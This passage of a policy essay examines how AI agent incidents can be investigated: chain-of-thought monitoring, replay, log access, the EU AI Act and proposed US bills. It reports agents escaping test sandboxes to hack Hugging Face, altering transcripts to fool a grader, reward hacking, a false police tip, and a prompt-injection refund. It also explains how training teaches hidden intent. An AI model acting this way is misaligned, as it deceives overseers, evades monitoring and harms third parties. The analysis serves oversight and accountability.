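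Written reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial word problems whose every step a program could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of that invalid reasoning had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which a casual reader could easily miss.

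Puduppully and colleagues cite the Hugging Face inquiry as an example of people treating reasoning text as a record of what models were doing. Their experiment used tiny models, so it cannot show that the inquiry went wrong, and they acknowledge that a model may reason usefully internally even when its written working is invalid. The inquiry could also draw on the agents' messages to one another. Those messages influenced what other agents did, so they are closer to cockpit conversation than reasoning text is.

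### Tasks that need written working

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives the main argument for trusting a model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought (CoT). METR compares this text to a scratchpad. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so it is unsurprising when the text doesn't mention the hint. But planning to sabotage a project without being noticed is probably too complicated to do without the scratchpad.

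To test this, METR chose maths questions that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, then supplied a clue to the answer. Some clues took several steps to decode, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. In just three of them, the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's, which required the model to acknowledge the clue. Models often failed Anthropic's test even when the clue was complex.

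METR also gave the reasoning text to another AI model without showing it the clue. That model flagged 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 3.8% of those that had not. This is accurate enough to help an investigator who already suspects a particular run, but it would be less useful for screening ordinary work. If one run in 1,000 involved something improper, the model would flag about 38 runs wrongly for each one it flagged correctly.

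METR tested models from 2025, which ignored the clues so often that METR had to tell them to use the clues. That instruction might have made the models more open about using them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also reports exceptions in small models, where the answer depended on the written reasoning but reading it did not always reveal what had influenced the answer.

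Jia and Mu's results still agree with METR's in one respect, because both found a closer connection between text and behaviour when the task was difficult. The Hugging Face attack took agents days of planning, so their reasoning text was probably a fairly good guide to their aims. Copying an account number from an invoice takes no planning. If the invoice agent misread a digit, its reasoning text would probably contain the wrong number and nothing else useful.

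### Silence and training

A pilot who worries about a lawsuit can keep quiet, at least on an ordinary flight. Training can produce a similar silence in every copy of a model. If a developer penalises the model during training whenever its reasoning text mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which too much pressure of this kind taught agents to hide their intent.

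Developers can choose not to penalise an agent's written reasoning, but that may not be enough to make it a reliable record. Young notes that in Anthropic's 2025 study, when models learned to rely more on hints through training that rewarded only results, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried that other companies would copy Astra's design and take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. OpenAI reportedly built Astra with looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it produces any text.

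A cockpit microphone works equally well with any crew, but how much an agent's written reasoning reveals depends on how the developer built and trained the model. So investigators can't assume that a finding about one version's reasoning holds for the next.

### Running the agent again

Investigators can restart an agent from its recorded inputs at any step, as many times as their computing budget allows, whereas they could not put the Air France crew back in the cockpit at 02:10:05 to see whether they would make the same mistake. They can then learn what changes the outcome without relying on the agent's own explanation. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model at different points to find where a hint that its reasoning text never mentions begins to affect its answer.

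*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that takes actions. In its example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund is the harmful action, but the mistake was the decision one step earlier. Shah's program returns to each step, lets the agent decide again many times and counts how often the bad result recurs. The agent committed itself at the last step where a new decision could still prevent the refund. The program identified the right step in artificial tests with a known cause. Shah used simulated tools because rerunning a real agent could issue real refunds.

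Suppose the bookkeeping firm had kept everything its invoice agent received. An investigator could run the agent 100 times on the original invoice and 100 times on a copy without the hidden text. If it chose the wrong account 90 times in the first set and never in the second, the hidden text would almost certainly be the cause. A misread digit would be harder to confirm. If the agent made that mistake in 1% of readings, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 new runs would not reproduce it.

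A repeated run often takes a different path. According to *Chronicle* (2026), this happens because the model's output can vary, the outside information its tools read may have changed, and the agent may retry a failed step a different number of times. Models normally pick each word partly at random. Developers can often turn that off with the temperature setting, but Shah notes that output from services shared by many customers still varies slightly, because rounding in the calculations depends on how many requests the computer handles together. He found that a model on his own machine, handling one request at a time with fixed random numbers, repeated its output exactly.

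*Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports that researchers repeated 536 failures three times each and confirmed that everything before the chosen step matched the original record in all 1,608 attempts. Even so, the failure did not always recur. An investigator therefore learns very little from rerunning an agent once and seeing it succeed.

Rerunning an agent's code without the model does not always reproduce the original run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps, without asking a model for new decisions. When they restored the recorded settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and score. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the additional 26 had previously differed only in printed output. Some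 matching runs still differed in ways these checks did not cover. In one pair, the same request received the same reply but changed the database differently.

An investigator rerunning an agent can keep the outside world constant by feeding it the recorded replies from its tools, but this works only while the agent makes the same requests. If it sends the bank a new query, the log contains no reply. The investigator then has to simulate one, so the rerun partly tests the simulation.

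The model itself may also be gone, because providers replace and retire models. A log can't restore a model, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found.

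## Who should read agent logs, and for what purpose?

An investigator who wanted to rerun the invoice agent would need everything it received. That record could include other clients' invoices, the bookkeeping firm's harness settings and the names of the employees who chose those settings. The dental practice wants to read the whole record, but the firm would prefer not to show it to anyone.

### The case against a single access rule

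Accident investigators keep cockpit audio private so that crews will go on speaking freely. Securities regulators use the Consolidated Audit Trail to find out which customer placed an order, but private litigants have no access to it. Criminal courts let the defence inspect the prosecution's evidence, because a record that only one side has examined is weak proof.

Suppose a single rule decided who could read the bookkeeping firm's log. If only a confidential safety body could read it, that body might discover hidden text in the invoice and warn other firms, but the bookkeeping firm could not use the log to recover its £3,800. If a regulator could read it and punish whoever set up the harness, the engineer who knew that the harness discarded inputs might keep quiet. If everyone in a dispute could read it, strangers would see other clients' invoices. Prevention arguably depends on candour,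 enforcement on knowing people's identities, and proof on letting the other side inspect the log, so any single rule would sacrifice at least one of them.

The older systems mostly record people, however, and it is less clear that the argument holds when the record is of an AI agent.

### Whose candour is at stake

A pilot who fears a lawsuit can decide not to mention being tired. There is no sign that an agent holds back for that reason, and its harness can store whatever it produces whether or not it does. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, an unsigned website, advises investigators to treat an agent's statements about itself as "artifacts, not testimony".

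Agents can still react to a reader. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter their transcripts because they expected a grading program to check them, but they put less effort into avoiding humans. The reader most likely to change what an agent writes is the one that scores or trains it. A developer who wants informative reasoning text therefore has more reason to keep it away from the training process than from a judge.

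The developer's staff are closer to the pilot's position. OpenAI's on-call employees decided in June that a suspicious test run did not need to stop, and only they can explain what they understood at the time. They will probably explain less if they expect to be dismissed or sued for what they say. Denmark's experience with air traffic controllers suggests that protecting people who report their own mistakes produces more reports.

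Employees may also need protection from their employers. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub for reports of AI incidents. People could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone, and the law would forbid employers to retaliate. The hub would be at NIST, which sets standards but does not enforce them, for the same reason that the FAA handed pilots' reports to NASA.

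A company has a weaker claim to such protection. The best argument for protecting a company is that it decides what to log, and may log less if every entry could be used against it. A similar concern underlies the American aviation law that stops the NTSB from disclosing some safety information that companies volunteer. But airlines are required to carry flight recorders, and a government could require agent logs in the same way. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies log less when courts can obtain the logs.

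The consequences also differ, since a pilot can lose a licence and a career, whereas a company mostly stands to lose money. If the law shields the company, the loss stays with whoever its agent harmed. In the Post Office scandal, for example, sub-postmasters went to prison while they could not get the records of Horizon's faults. It makes more sense to protect individuals' explanations, and perhaps a report that a company volunteers, than the log that the company already had.

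### When a regulator needs a name

Enforcers eventually need identities, but the log does not have to contain them. An agent log could record a code for the person who gave the instruction while the operator kept the list of names, as brokers now do for the Consolidated Audit Trail.

The operator's identity is harder to leave out. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language report citing Bloomberg, describes a Claude model that filled in a form on a police website. The model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description in a murder case, and left the name and contact fields blank. The police could have interviewed a human witness, but nothing in the form linked the tip to Anthropic.

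Identifying the responsible employee would matter less if companies had to pay for harm regardless of who was at fault. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Under such a rule, a victim would not have to prove that an engineer had been careless, but would still have to show that the company's agent caused the harm, which took a week and some luck in the Hugging Face case.

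### What the other side has to see

The claim about proof is the best supported. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack left out most of the relevant activity. The investigators could show this because they had another record to compare it with. A victim who received only the excerpts the operator considered relevant would be in a worse position than the investigators, because the operator would also be the victim's opponent.

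A log can be inspected without being published, though. The Canadian courts released the Halifax recording only to the people involved in the case, and a judge could do the same with an agent log. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces that show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could then check a company's account without suing it. But a raw trace of the Hugging Face attack would have contained stolen credentials and working attack commands, so somebody would have to edit it before publication, and readers would again depend on the editor.

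### One log behind several gates

A log can therefore serve all three purposes if different readers can see different parts of it under different conditions. In the dental case, the arrangement might look like this.

| Reader | What the reader sees | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety body | The transcripts without clients' names, and staff's confidential explanations | Find the cause and warn other firms |
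| Regulator | Records of the payment, and names on request | Decide whether a firm broke a rule |
| The practice's expert | The full record of the task and the harness's settings, under a court order | Test the firm's account and testify |
| Practice manager | The records of her own purchase | Check what happened and complain |

For this to work, someone must save the complete original before anyone makes an edited copy, and give its hash to an outsider so that readers can check that their copies came from the same log. Someone other than the bookkeeping firm must also decide who may read which copy. A judge can do that in a large lawsuit, but a hearing would cost more than the £3,800 at stake here. Small cases need an automatic right, such as access to the records of one's own transaction.

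The rules must also settle whether filing a log with the safety body makes the firm's original secret too. If it did, a firm could hide a damaging record by filing it first. American aviation law avoids part of this problem because passengers can still demand Boeing's repair records after the NTSB has seen them. The safety body should likewise keep its own copy and its interviews private, while the bookkeeping firm's original remains available to a court.

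Some information will still leak between readers. If an engineer tells the safety body in confidence that the harness discards inputs, and the body publishes a warning about that fault, the practice's lawyers will know what to ask for. They could not quote the engineer, but that may not reassure the engineer much.

NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) make a similar distinction. Companies, researchers and governments share information continually to learn from it, whereas incident reporting means formally notifying an authority within a set period. The slides warn against designing information sharing in a way that accidentally triggers a duty to report. Keeping the two separate helps participants speak openly, but it could also let a company discuss a serious problem with its peers for months before any authority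 hears of it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These systems include AI that helps to hire staff, judge creditworthiness or run critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the systems perform.

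The article specifies what a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification (for example, matching faces in a crowd). That log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the Act leaves the contents open. It does not expressly require a log to hold reasoning text, everything an agent read or the identity of the agent that delegated a task.

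Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, though data protection law can change that period. A national authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons. An agent that pays invoices is not on the Act's high-risk list, so these articles would not have helped the dental practice even if all four firms had been in Dublin.

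Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The report is generally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This rule protects the system as evidence but does not mention its logs, which a harness might be overwriting in the meantime.

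The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 also depends on the high-risk category, so it will have little practical effect before then.

The Act's logging and reporting articles also give an injured person no right to read a log. Under a separate EU directive on defective products, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so a practice that lost money to a misdirected payment could not use it.

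### Whether the law reaches internal test models

Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure those models and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, but OpenAI never released the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

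The Act also excludes research, testing and development that happens before a model goes on sale. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which means a planned trial of a system doing its intended job. OpenAI intended its test to stay inside sealed environments, and the agents reached the real world by escaping.

About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to customers, so Article 55 might still cover their part in the attack. The Act's preamble also states that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a preamble helps courts interpret a law and does not create duties by itself, so the preamble is weak ground for requiring a company to report what an unreleased model did.

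The gap matters because developers test their most capable models, sometimes with reduced safeguards, before selling them. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet.

American authorities have relied on existing powers instead. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena some weeks later. In October the Trump administration told AI companies to notify people affected by incidents involving their models and to fix the problems. The Insider describes this as a call in one place and an obligation in another, so its legal force is unclear.

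### The industry's exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance drafted a scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Nvidia published it for comment on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation, an open-source organisation, is hosting the discussion. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model and promises learning "rather than blame".

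Members would report an incident if an AI system accessed someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it had no authority to. They would also report some near misses. Under the draft quoted by Axios, a company would have to report an attack even if it had believed the target was simulated.

Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. A confidential first report would go to SAFE within four business days. A public factual report would follow within 30 days "when appropriate", and an account of repairs within 90 days.

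If SAFE's deadlines had run from Monday 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the first report would have been due that Friday, the public one by 19 August and the report on repairs by 18 October. OpenAI admitted its part within days and published its technical report on 26 August, so SAFE would have sped things up only slightly. It might have made more difference earlier if the escape in May had counted as a reportable near miss, because other companies could then have checked their own test environments before July.

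Members would also have to preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. The list is good but omits the harness's change history and the state of the tools. By Axios's description, members would not necessarily have to hand this evidence over. Justin Boitano of Nvidia wants cybersecurity experts to have access to it, and government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

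SAFE differs from NASA's system in two ways that affect how candid reports are likely to be. Pilots and mechanics report to NASA as individuals, but companies would report to SAFE, so an engineer whose employer preferred silence would have no obvious way to use it. The FAA also offers limited immunity to pilots who report, while SAFE gives companies no legal protection for what they disclose. No law backs SAFE's promise of confidentiality, so a state attorney general could probably obtain a report by subpoena.

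Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Nvidia is a sponsor, SAFE was still a draft, and no member had yet filed a report on itself. The lack of immunity helps victims, because a company could not use SAFE to keep its own log from them. But the dental practice would gain nothing from SAFE if the invoice agent had misread a digit, because the draft covers security incidents, not ordinary mistakes.

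### Two designs for an investigations board

Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 18 November 2026. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, using published criteria, and Congress would oversee its work. The bill also provides for rules on conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material.

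The board would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, but accounts of its effect on liability differ. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign liability, which would leave a victim free to rely on them in court. ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings, which would be closer to the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. If ExecutiveGov's account is right, it would matter a great deal whether the board published the underlying facts separately, as the NTSB does.

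Neither account mentions a power to compel evidence, but a rival bill that Democratic senator Ed Markey introduced in September includes one. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes an independent five-member board with subpoena power and a duty to publish its findings. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports the critics' argument for the proposal, which is that companies now largely investigate their own agents and have a conflict of interest.

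An investigator without subpoena power has to accept the terms it is offered, as the outside team at OpenAI did. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, also lacked that power and relied on companies' cooperation. The government dismissed its members in January 2025. An executive order created the board, whereas either new bill would establish one by law.

Markey's board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. People might hesitate to admit mistakes to a body that can summon them, which is the problem the FAA had in 1975. The board would not be a regulator, which should help, but NASA's system has the advantage of having no investigators of its own. The U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in June, would place voluntary reporting of AI flaws with NIST instead.

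All three bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

| Scheme | Who reads the records | What they can obtain | Who gets protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Companies' trade secrets |
| SAFE | The exchange; the public sees some reports | Companies' reports; members preserve the logs | Nobody has legal immunity |
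| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board inside CISA | Not clear from published accounts | Companies and staff, at least from the board itself |
| Markey's bill | An independent board, which publishes its findings | Evidence under subpoena | People and organisations that report near misses |

### METR's conditions

METR published its own proposal in late July, shortly before it began work at OpenAI. It had documented 44 incidents in May in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

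According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, those researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or recreate the environments, and interview staff. They would also use AI models to search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, they would retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker first inquiry to establish the basic facts.

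OpenAI met only some of these conditions, since its outside investigators could not run the main model or examine its training. According to The Next Web's summary, OpenAI reported that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and earned the reward. An outsider with access to the training records could have checked how often training rewarded such exploits.

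A company has good reasons to refuse some of this. Its training data and methods are among its most valuable secrets, and giving more people access to a model that has just hacked another company is risky. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, which made it safer but also removed the best way to test what had caused the attack.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Under its arrangement with METR at the time, Anthropic could veto publication or cut any part of the review. It made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since offered METR better terms.

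Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without prior approval, and that Anthropic can redact only limited matters such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design.

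The terms sound broader in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. According to the review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing parts. Anthropic did let METR publish a disagreement. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

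These terms are better suited to preventing harm than to proving it. METR does not represent Anthropic's customers or anyone Anthropic's agents might harm, and a victim has no right to see what METR reads. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, because no law requires it.

### The people in the logs

An agent log can capture people who have never heard of the agent, whereas a cockpit recorder captures a few professionals who know that it is running. If the practice's purchasing agent searched the manager's mailbox to find out who the "usual supplier" was, its transcript might include emails about patients' treatment, and an investigator looking for a bank account number would have to read through them.

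Logs of an incident can also contain other people's data. The agents at Hugging Face downloaded four private code repositories, and inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Any transcript that kept the output of those commands would contain copies of what they took, so a log kept as evidence of a theft may need as much protection as the stolen material.

Removing names protects people less in a transcript than in a trading database. An email about "the only orthodontist on the island" identifies its subject without a name. NASA's analysts remove such clues from pilots' reports, but nobody could do that by hand for transcripts of millions of tokens. An AI model could do most of the work, but it would make some mistakes, and it might delete something an investigator needs.

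Investigators can avoid making copies of the data by working on the operator's machines, as METR's staff did at OpenAI. Outsiders who hold the data themselves become a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and, in May, tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. But an operator who supplies the room and the computers also controls what the investigators can see. A neutral host would reduce both risks, though somebody would have to pay for it.

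Privacy law limits how long anyone can keep the logs. In the EU and Britain, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, although it may keep what it needs for a legal claim. A company has a weaker case for keeping logs that nobody yet has reason to dispute. A sensible compromise would be to store most transcripts briefly and preserve the relevant ones as soon as someone reports a problem, much as a crew should stop the voice recorder after an incident. This would not help with fraud discovered after the company had deleted the other transcripts.

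A lawsuit can also override promises made to users. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The order lasted until that September. The court later told OpenAI to give its opponents 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not parties to the case, and most had no practical way to object. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI stored none of their data. That gave them the most privacy, but it would also leave the least evidence after an accident involving one of their agents.
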